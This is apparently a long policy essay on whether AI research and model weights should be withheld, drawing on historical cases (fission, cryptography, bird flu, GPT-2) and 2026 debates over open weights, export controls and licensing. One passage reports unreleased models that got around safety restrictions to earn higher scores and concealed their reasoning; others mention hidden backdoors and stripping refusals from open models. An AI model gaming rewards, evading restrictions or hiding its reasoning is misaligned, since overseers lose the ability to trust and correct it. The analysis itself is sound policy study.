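Ball and Hackemann collect evidence that this is already happening. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 requests that the model must refuse. About half of those requests concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can also influence a model's answers. After Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's model, its tone shifted, apparently because its standing instructions had changed. Censorship can also spread unintentionally. Western models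 have withheld information when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had shaped so much of their training text.

Not all of this is clearly misuse, since countries disagree about where free speech ends. Ball and Hackemann therefore limit "misuse" to uses that violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users. They also consider the objection that they exaggerate the problem, since a government can simply ban a model it dislikes and courts in democracies can restrain abuse. Bans do work, but people are better off knowing that a model is missing than trusting one with hidden omissions. Courts offer little help when the state itself does the censoring.

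Their examples show that censors use alignment methods, but not how much censorship would have occurred if researchers had never published those methods. Those likely to misuse the methods are governments and the companies that train leading models. They can hire experts to develop similar techniques, so many of them are above what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Keeping the research secret would do little to stop them and would deprive auditors of knowledge they need to detect anything hidden in a model.

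Ball and Hackemann therefore want companies to disclose how they align their models, at least to independent auditors, and researchers to build tests for suppressed information that work without a company's cooperation. They also want enough competing models that users can leave a censored one. They do not ask anyone to stop or conceal alignment research, but they discuss the opposing view that it should stop and that ways around refusals are insurance for people who live under censorship. Such workarounds would help poisoners as well as dissidents, so they are a poor substitute for being able to choose another model.

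Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that every technical paper on alignment should include a short assessment of whether its method would help malicious people. This would take little effort and might reveal some dangers before publication, but experience with similar requirements is discouraging. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis which found that most of the impact statements researchers wrote for another leading AI conference in 2020 were superficial and emphasised the benefits. ICML's 2026 instructions allowed authors to use a stock sentence when the ethical implications of their work were already well established.

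## What has happened when researchers held work back?

Scientists tried to hold back dangerous results long before AI became a concern. Three earlier attempts, involving nuclear fission, cryptography and bird flu, are well documented.

### Fission in 1939 and 1940

Physicists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared Germany might make a bomb using a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. In the spring of 1939 he and a few friends asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Under their plan, which Weart describes in his 1976 history *Scientists with a secret*, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain,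 France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

Several American groups and two leading British physicists agreed to cooperate. Enrico Fermi, the senior nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered Szilard with "Nuts!" but accepted the majority's wish and delayed his own group's paper. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to the pact or that private copies would stay out of Germany. They also feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news release had led them to believe that an American group had already announced the main result.

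After Joliot refused, Columbia released the papers it had held back for about three weeks. On 22 April, the French team published its estimate of the number of neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and official research followed in both countries.

A second attempt to withhold results was more successful. In the spring of 1940 Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a nuclear reactor. Szilard wanted to keep the measurement secret and Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded Fermi not to publish it. Later that year German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

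This may have been the most valuable secret in this history. Its value depended on luck, because nobody at Columbia could have known that the Germans would make a mistake that a published figure would have corrected.

In June 1940 two physicists in California published work that was a step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with bombs. Their colleagues' protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, win support for a committee that read papers on fission before journals printed them. Within weeks the committee had stopped all sensitive American publications on the subject, without the government's involvement. But Soviet physicists noticed that prominent names had vanished from the international journals, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

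### Voluntary review of cryptography

In the mid-1970s, university researchers in the United States invented powerful new ways to encrypt messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, feared that other governments would adopt them. Its director, Bobby Inman, first sought a law to restrict publication but found no political support. From about 1981, the NSA instead invited researchers to send it their papers when submitting them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, but authors could refuse.

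In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Wallerstein (1982) counted about 46 papers that had gone through the NSA's voluntary review. The NSA saw a security problem in only two, and it settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Authors who disagreed with the NSA could appeal to a committee of five, including three members to be appointed by the president's science adviser. George Davida, the only member of the planning group to dissent, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. He had reason to be wary, because the government had briefly placed one of his inventions under a secrecy order.

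Inman told Stanford University's magazine that the review lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). The review kept very little secret, because the most important ideas were public before it started. By then, 7,000 people had written to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a report on one of them. The NSA had reviewed and approved the grant that helped pay for that work. According to an internal history, the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

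The ideas also did less damage than Inman had feared, because few people outside governments wanted strong encryption at first. By 2014 he was worried about thieves stealing designs from American companies, and said that in hindsight he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect those companies. If the law the NSA wanted had passed, it might have delayed a defence that the agency's director later thought the country needed.

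Cryptography was unusually well suited to voluntary review. Wallerstein notes that it had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and that they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject as well as they did, but still worried that a single "blockbuster" paper would slip through. There are far more AI researchers, and no government agency has comparable expertise in AI.

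### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. The US government asked its advisory board on biosecurity to review the teams' papers. That December the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish them without the details that would help someone misuse the work.

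The journals agreed, although they had no legal duty to. The board wanted scientists with a legitimate need to receive the missing details, but this part of the plan failed. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency willing to run one. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice. Its members had also come to think the work less dangerous than it first seemed. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they voted unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 to publish the other. *Nature* printed its paper on 2 May, four to five months after the board first advised cutting it.

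The researchers' voluntary pause had more effect. In January 2012, 39 flu scientists agreed to stop experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In that time the government introduced a policy for reviewing risky research before funding it, which the board had recommended in 2007, and it completed a stricter policy for H5N1 research soon afterwards. The pause gave officials time to write rules that applied before the next experiment, though it did not keep any finding secret. The rules covered only government-funded research.

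### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to hold back an AI model. In February 2019 it announced its text generator GPT-2 but released only a small version with 124 million weights. It withheld the training data and the full model of about 1.5 billion weights because it thought people might use the model to write misleading news, spam and abuse. OpenAI then released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

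OpenAI used a staged release, in which a developer publishes weaker versions first and watches for misuse before publishing stronger ones. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that this was meant to give it time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, adds that OpenAI hoped society would use the time to adapt.

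Many AI researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked at Nvidia, told The Verge that it put academics at a disadvantage. Most could not afford the computing power to recreate the model, but a determined and well-funded group could, such as a state that wanted to spread propaganda. On this view, OpenAI was keeping the model from the people least likely to misuse it. Delip Rao, an expert on text generation, doubted that the model would help propagandists much, because they mostly copy and paste existing stories. He thought OpenAI had called the model too dangerous without doing enough to prove it.

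Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that the company had been concerned about a wider class of increasingly capable systems as well as GPT-2 itself, and admitted that it should have been clearer about this. He added that OpenAI could not reverse a release. His reply is a good argument for practising restraint on a model that doesn't need it, but a weaker one for telling the public that the model was dangerous, which is what newspapers mostly reported.

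Other groups soon caught up. OpenAI had published a paper describing its work, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could try to repeat it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. Later in August, two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-sized copy, using cloud computing that *Wired* valued at about $50,000. OpenAI withheld its full-sized model for nine months, but this kept a model of that size from the public for about six months.

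OpenAI and its partners used the delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model for research. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the 355-million-weight model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, from jihadism to anarchism. Its experiment did not show that any extremist had tried this.

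OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, and judged this too inaccurate to use alone. If, for example, 100 of 10,000 articles came from a machine and a detector judged each kind of article correctly 95 per cent of the time, it would catch 95 of the machine's articles and wrongly flag 495 written by people.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. Withholding the model might have prevented some misuse, but the Brown students' copy had been available for more than two months, so it is more likely that GPT-2 was not very useful to criminals. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

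OpenAI's nine-month gradual release of its text generator probably did more to establish a custom than to prevent harm. Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all withheld larger versions of their own text generators that year. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

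A staged release also fails if the later stages leak. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's own computers and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights after 12 days. Misuse can also escape notice if the developer chooses who tests each stage, because testers may fear losing access if they report embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore suggests that a neutral third party should decide who gets early access.

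### A program that proposed poisons

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, describes an experiment at a small drug-discovery company in the United States. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference about how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. The company used its software, which it had built to find medicines, to look for poisons instead. In under six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Some were existing chemical weapons, and others were new.

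Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules. The ratings were predictions, and the program did not show that anyone could make the new molecules. Aum Shinrikyo already knew which nerve gas it wanted but struggled to make and spread it, a problem that a list of 40,000 candidates would not have solved.

The paper announced that the search was possible but left out the specifics, including the list of new molecules. Anyone with similar software and the right training could probably repeat the search, so withholding the list protects mainly against people who can do chemistry but can't run the software. Withholding it may still be worthwhile, since publishing it would have added little to the warning. It is not known whether anyone has since repeated the search for a malicious purpose, and anyone who had would have no reason to announce it.

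### Restricted models and data in 2026

OpenAI had promised to release GPT-2 within months if nothing went wrong. By 2026 companies were instead offering structured access, in which approved people use a system without receiving its weights. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of an April article in TIME, gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind as examples. The companies restricted them out of concern that the abilities legitimate researchers use could also help hackers or people seeking biological weapons.

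Structured access avoids the problem that defeated the bird flu plan. The advisory board could not find an agency to pass on the missing details, whereas an AI company already runs the computers that customers use and can cut off anyone who abuses them. Structured access does less to settle who should decide which scientists qualify. The cryptographers of 1981 could at least appeal to a committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority, and an AI company could offer scientists a similar appeal.

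How long the restrictions delay attackers depends on how soon rivals release comparable models. If the best downloadable models are only several months behind the best private ones, as the Singapore Consensus estimates, defenders have about that long to repair their software before attackers can download something comparable. That is enough time to fix many software flaws, but not to prepare for a new pathogen, where the defence may be a vaccine. The restrictions also do not delay a customer who passes the checks under a false name.

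A proposal in *Science* in February 2026 would restrict data instead of finished models. More than 100 researchers endorsed it. According to Newsmax, they want governments to limit public access to a narrow set of new and sensitive data on pathogens, much as they already do with personal health records. Most biological data would stay open. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the paper's authors, said legitimate researchers should have access, but nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it."

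The proposal would make it harder to undo data filtering in biology models, because an attacker would have to obtain the missing data before fine-tuning on it. It would not help with data that people have already copied, which is presumably why it focuses on new data.

Deciding what belongs in the narrow band is also difficult. Pannu says no framework with expert backing identifies which datasets are dangerous, so developers currently decide for themselves. Governments would also have to run the system fairly for scientists in poorer countries, as the proposal asks. The comparison with health records is encouraging because agencies in several countries already vet researchers and give them controlled access to sensitive records, whereas no similar system was ready for the bird flu papers in 2012.

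### Restraint for other reasons

A company may also hold back a model because it can't control the model, whoever the users are. In autumn 2026 the Indian magazine Business Today relayed an Axios report about arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with them. The companies' unreleased models were reportedly far more capable than the public ones, and researchers had not found reliable ways to control them during internal tests. Some models learned to get around safety restrictions to earn higher scores, and some concealed their reasoning. Some employees thought they could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

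Keeping such a model inside the company stops malicious customers from using it but does little to prevent accidents, because the company's staff still run it. The model that led the break-in at Hugging Face was unreleased. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. The company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, which is a more direct response to the danger than delaying a release. Companies are also considering giving customers access only through particular business, scientific or mathematical applications. This might reduce misuse but would not address the risks of internal use.

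Commercial incentives complicate both kinds of restraint. Keeping weights private protects a company's revenue as well as the public, and releasing a risky model early may gain it customers. Some employees told Axios they feared executives would put commercial interests first. OpenAI responded that it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back a model even at a commercial cost.

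Outsiders can't be sure why a company restricts a model, but they can look at whom the restriction affects. A company worried about malicious users should check who its customers are and turn some of them away. If it doubts its control over the model, it should also limit how its own staff use the model. A company that withholds only the weights and sells access to anyone who pays may have good security reasons, but the same policy would also benefit it if the model were harmless.

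The motives are hard to separate in practice. Joliot's team objected to secrecy on principle but also wanted credit and money. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who defied the NSA, later admitted to Corrigan-Gibbs that ego had guided him more than trying to work out what was right. Joliot's team and Hellman both chose to publish, so self-interest can distort judgment towards openness as easily as towards secrecy.

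### What made restraint last

The table compares the cases by how many people could have broken the restraint, how hard the work was to repeat, and whether those involved agreed that they should hold back.

| Case | Others able to publish | Difficulty of repeating the work | Agreement to hold back | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | One team in Paris | High | The French refused | About three weeks |
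| Fission, 1940 | A small circle of physicists | High | Strong, because of the war | Until government secrecy took over |
| Cryptography | A few dozen researchers | Low | Voluntary, with one early dissenter | About ten years, with very little withheld |
| Bird flu papers | Two teams | High | Scientists disagreed | Under five months |
| GPT-2 | More than five groups | Moderate, and falling | Many laboratories, but not all | About six months |

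Fission research did not stay secret in early 1939, even though only two groups in the world were doing the crucial experiment, because one of them published. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. The 1940 agreement held partly because it did not depend on each physicist's judgment. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, so Breit and a few editors could stop a paper even if its authors had missed its significance. AI research has no equivalent checkpoint, because researchers can put papers online without asking an editor.

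Cost mattered more for GPT-2, because two students could afford to replicate it. A leading model now costs vastly more to train, and its developer usually publishes much less about the training. Both make it harder to copy than GPT-2 was, but distillation lets a rival spend less, so high cost is better at delaying a copy than preventing one.

Agreements to hold work back were most effective when researchers shared a fear. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, wrote to Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier, but that the country was now essentially on "a war basis". No event comparable to the war united the flu scientists or the AI researchers of 2019. They disagreed about whether the work was dangerous, and some believed that secrecy was the greater threat to the public.

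Szilard understood that holding work back also requires some people to give up more than others. He wrote to the government's uranium committee suggesting extra pay for young physicists who were not yet well known and could not publish. Breit promised to print the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. AI conferences could also publish withheld papers with their original dates, which would help a student who feared losing credit to a rival but would do little for a company that expects to make money by selling a model before its competitors do.

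## Should the weights of capable models be withheld?

In 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy thought that closed software hides malicious projects, and called it unethical because its existence puts humanity at greater risk. But they also feared that open code would let others convert a safe AI into a malevolent one, and wrote that it was "unclear what the solution to prevent this would be". They took some hope from the founding of OpenAI, then a non-profit, but it later kept the weights of its leading models private.

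Pistono and Yampolskiy's argument concerned source code, the instructions that programmers write. An expert can often work out what a program is for by reading its source code, but nobody can do that with billions of weights. Outsiders can test a downloaded model at length and still miss a backdoor because they never try the input that triggers it. A malicious group that wants secrecy also won't publish its model, even if others publish theirs. Openness is therefore less likely to expose a malicious project than Pistono and Yampolskiy hoped, while the danger of conversion is greater for weights than for code.

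Weights are riskier to publish than most research because they give the recipient a working model. Someone who reads a paper on training methods still needs data, chips and skilled staff to build a model, while someone who downloads the weights needs only the hardware to run it. RUSI describes weights as a file that is very expensive to produce but trivial to copy.

Open-weight models also come with "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* puts it. A developer can publish withheld weights later, but can't recall them once they are published. This is a good reason to take time over the decision. It is a weaker reason to withhold weights permanently, because people who could have used the model go without its benefits for as long as they wait.

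### The case for openness

The question became politically urgent in the United States in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered acting against open models, for instance by sanctioning Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models.

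Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories when Lichtenberg (2026) reported on it in Fortune that day, and CBS News later counted more than 70. The list has since grown to more than 200 organisations, including Google and OpenAI, which keep their strongest models closed.

Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, lower prices through competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. A government that restricted open models would give up these benefits, though they don't make anyone safer from a malicious builder.

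On security, the signatories say defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They add that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that open models carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. But they think that more people looking for weaknesses will find and fix more of them, as happened with open-source software.

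Their best evidence comes from Hugging Face, one of the signatories. When it investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on closed models blocked its work, so it used open-weight models instead. It needed nobody's permission to use them, which matters in an emergency, when an investigator can't wait for a supplier to correct a filter.

The example doesn't show that defenders need the newest weights to be public. The closed models refused the work, but nothing suggests they were incapable of it. A scheme that gave approved security teams a less restricted version could also have solved the problem, if Hugging Face had joined it beforehand. Small organisations are the least likely to have made such arrangements, so they gain the most from a model they can download.

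In a more cautious article in *Science* in October 2024, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues found that evidence of marginal risk from open models was limited for many kinds of misuse. Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn't improve security* summarises their example of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent email written for one particular victim. Writing the email is seldom the hard part, because the criminal must also get past protections in browsers, email services and operating systems. The researchers therefore thought strengthening those protections would do more good than restricting AI.

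They also warned that making developers liable for other people's misuse would probably have the same effect as ordering them to close their models. But they accepted that closed models are sometimes the better choice, and said that limited evidence of added risk did not mean there was no added risk.

Their evidence is now old because it concerns models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which could draft a phishing email but could not sustain an intrusion for days. Their reasoning about defences still applies to fraud, but it applies less well to harms that have no easy defence at a later stage, and those harms are the main reason for withholding weights.

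### The case for limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter three days after it appeared. In a statement published by Anthropic, he denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories about access, customers' control and, at least for some uses, competition.

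He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, he feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. The defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccine production.

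Amodei wants tests before release to settle whether attackers would gain more, and he doesn't claim to have proved that they would. But his example weakens the signatories' comparison with open-source software. Finding a flaw in public code helps because users want the repair and install it. If researchers discover that an open model can help make a weapon, someone who wants the weapon will keep that version rather than switch to a repaired one.

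Tech Against Terrorism similarly warns in *Guardrails Under Test* that people can probably remove the refusals from every open-weight model, so a release could be "catastrophically irreversible". RUSI adds that a criminal who runs a model on his own hardware has little need to deal with anyone else, so there may be no company that could notice him or give the police records. It wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to such use before it becomes routine.

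Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, though Amodei says that protecting American companies from competition has never been his aim. Nvidia sells chips, and The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* points out that open-weight models widen the chip market beyond a handful of large developers. The same article, a Reuters report, says that OpenAI's executives have expressed scepticism about open-weight models, although OpenAI signed the letter. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right.

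The two sides agree more than their public argument suggested. Neither wants a ban, and both admit that open weights carry risks. They disagree about what should happen before a release. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass a safety test first.

Waiting for demonstrated harm before withholding weights is sensible for most models, because most can do only modest damage. But if a model might help someone start an epidemic, waiting means discovering the mistake too late to correct it. *Beyond the Binary* proposes opening models in tiers, based on how well the developer has shown each model to be safe. Deciding where the tiers begin is difficult, but this approach puts the burden of proof on developers of the few models whose release could do the most harm.

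### How much time withholding buys

Keeping weights private delays attackers only until someone publishes a comparable model. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Its newer estimate is about 4 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the gap at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

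The delay varies a lot between tasks, so the average matters little to an attacker who needs one particular ability. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but does better than some of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If that is true, there was no delay for that task.

The value of a few months' delay depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose a new closed model reveals flaws in the software that hospitals use, and the hospitals need six months to install all the repairs. If attackers get an open model with the same ability after four months, the hospitals are exposed for two months, but if attackers get it after seven, the repairs will have been finished a month earlier.

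Now suppose the threat is a new virus and a vaccine takes two years. A four-month delay leaves the public exposed for 20 months and a seven-month delay for 17. The extra three months, which determine whether the hospitals are safe, make little difference here. For biological threats, the delay would do more good if governments used it for quicker measures to prevent an attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

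Defenders also have to use the time they gain when a model's weights are withheld. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to find software flaws and distribute repairs. It also told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including access to the most capable models where appropriate. Withholding weights works best alongside such a programme. If a company withholds the model from defenders too, the delay is wasted because nobody learns what to repair.

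One country can't guarantee the delay, because a release in any other country would end it. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic flagged its model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's caution had no effect on what DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published. DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1 that May, and R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, though these don't measure knowledge of weapons and so don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous.

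Chinese developers now lead in open models. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Chinese models were the three most heavily used in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. An August article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

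This is a good argument against a general American ban, but some restraint is still useful. The delay exists because the companies with the strongest models withhold their weights. If one of them published the weights of its best model, the delay would disappear immediately. An American company whose model only matches Kimi K3 would achieve little by withholding the weights. Restraint therefore matters most at the few American companies that are still ahead.

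China might also withhold weights for its own reasons. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, because an epidemic would threaten China too.

### Testing before release

The June order set up voluntary tests. It directed the National Security Agency and other departments to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The agency's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also help the government choose which partners will get the model early to strengthen their defences.

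By mid-October the administration had not published the details. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the system covered. He called the system "de facto" licensing, although the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licences. A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test from a government that buys its products and regulates its exports.

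Over the summer, the administration told leading developers that it would not put open-weight models through the voluntary tests, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. On 24 November, a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for such models.

The government therefore tests only models that a developer could later withdraw, which excludes open models. There is a political reason for this, since Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer and American ones would bear the burden alone. But an article in Tech Policy Press argues that, although a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, this is no reason to exempt them from risk reviews. That seems right, because a developer should know what its model can do before making a decision it can't reverse.

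The order's benchmark covers cyber attacks, but Tech Against Terrorism complains that nobody plans to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. It suggests testing, before an open release, how well a model's refusals resist removal. Almost every current model would fail this test. A more useful test would assume the refusals are gone and measure what the model can still do, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

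The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, has proposed a way to encourage testing without a ban. Leading laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests granting the exemption to laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that few models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. A fixed schedule might also pressure evaluators to approve models on time.

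### Licensing and free speech

A licensing law would go further by forbidding developers to publish the weights of a capable model without the government's permission. In the United States, such a law might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards.

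The best-known precedent concerns cryptography. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, but the State Department refused permission under its export rules. According to an essay in Lawfare, he sued, and a federal district court held that his source code, like his paper, was speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

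It is unsettled whether the same reasoning covers weights. The court relied on the fact that programmers write source code in a language people can read. Nobody writes or reads weights, so it is harder to say whose ideas they express. The essay concludes that there is no general right to distribute them. A second essay in Lawfare argues nearly the opposite, that language models are built from human expression and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". That would make them very hard to restrict, though the essay accepts that AI systems can still be regulated.

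Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that a law restricting the publication of weights could sometimes be unconstitutional but denies that safety laws generally are. The argument for a right to publish weights seems weakest when a model is dangerous because of what it does, such as breaking into a computer, and strongest when the government dislikes what the model says.

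*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide whether weights are speech. For other kinds of licence, American courts have asked for clear criteria, quick decisions and a prompt hearing before a judge. Similar rules for AI would be worth having even if weights are not speech, since a government that can block a model because it is dangerous might also try to block one because of the opinions in its output.

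### Export controls

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it.

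The next day the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised that anyone in any country could use it. The release gave foreign customers who had lost access to Claude an alternative, even if a less capable one. It was hardly a response to the order, since Z.ai must have had the model ready beforehand.

A government can't apply the same kind of order to weights that are already public. An earlier article in Just Security explains that controlling weights before publication would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, and a model that only approved people can download is no longer open. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 avoided the problem by covering certain closed weights and exempting published ones, which left the weights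 that are easiest to misuse uncontrolled.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. Advanced chips are one plausible point, since few companies make them and nobody can copy them like a file. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips because he thinks China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips on 16 November. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

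Chip controls can slow the training of large models, though smuggling and distillation weaken them. They hardly affect someone who alters an existing model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, says the United States should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and cause serious unintended harm. Whether chip controls fail depends on the aim, because they may still delay a government even though they are badly suited to stopping criminals.

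In July, Uren wrote that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, but by late November officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company, according to The Straits Times. They were considering a rule that would make American businesses disclose their use of Chinese models, such as the Alibaba model that Airbnb uses to answer customers. Two Republican House committee chairs wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models.

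These proposals might reduce American dependence on China, but they would not hinder a malicious builder. Amodei objected to a ban on business use because people who want to do harm are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. A disclosure rule has the same problem, since a criminal won't disclose which model he uses.

### Duties on hosting companies

Most people who use a large open-weight model rent access from a company that hosts it. RUSI estimates that the hardware to run a leading open-weight model would cost roughly £220,000 to £260,000. A petty criminal who wants a model that strong therefore has to use a host, and the hosts RUSI reviewed did not appear to filter every request.

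A government could require companies that host models to filter their use. Filters that work with any model already exist, and developers could go on publishing weights. Truth on the Market argues that firms providing access are often the best placed to act against misuse, and Tech Against Terrorism also wants legal duties to extend to them. The rule would have to cover nearly every host, because a determined customer will look for one without a filter, but some hosts will operate in countries that don't have the rule.

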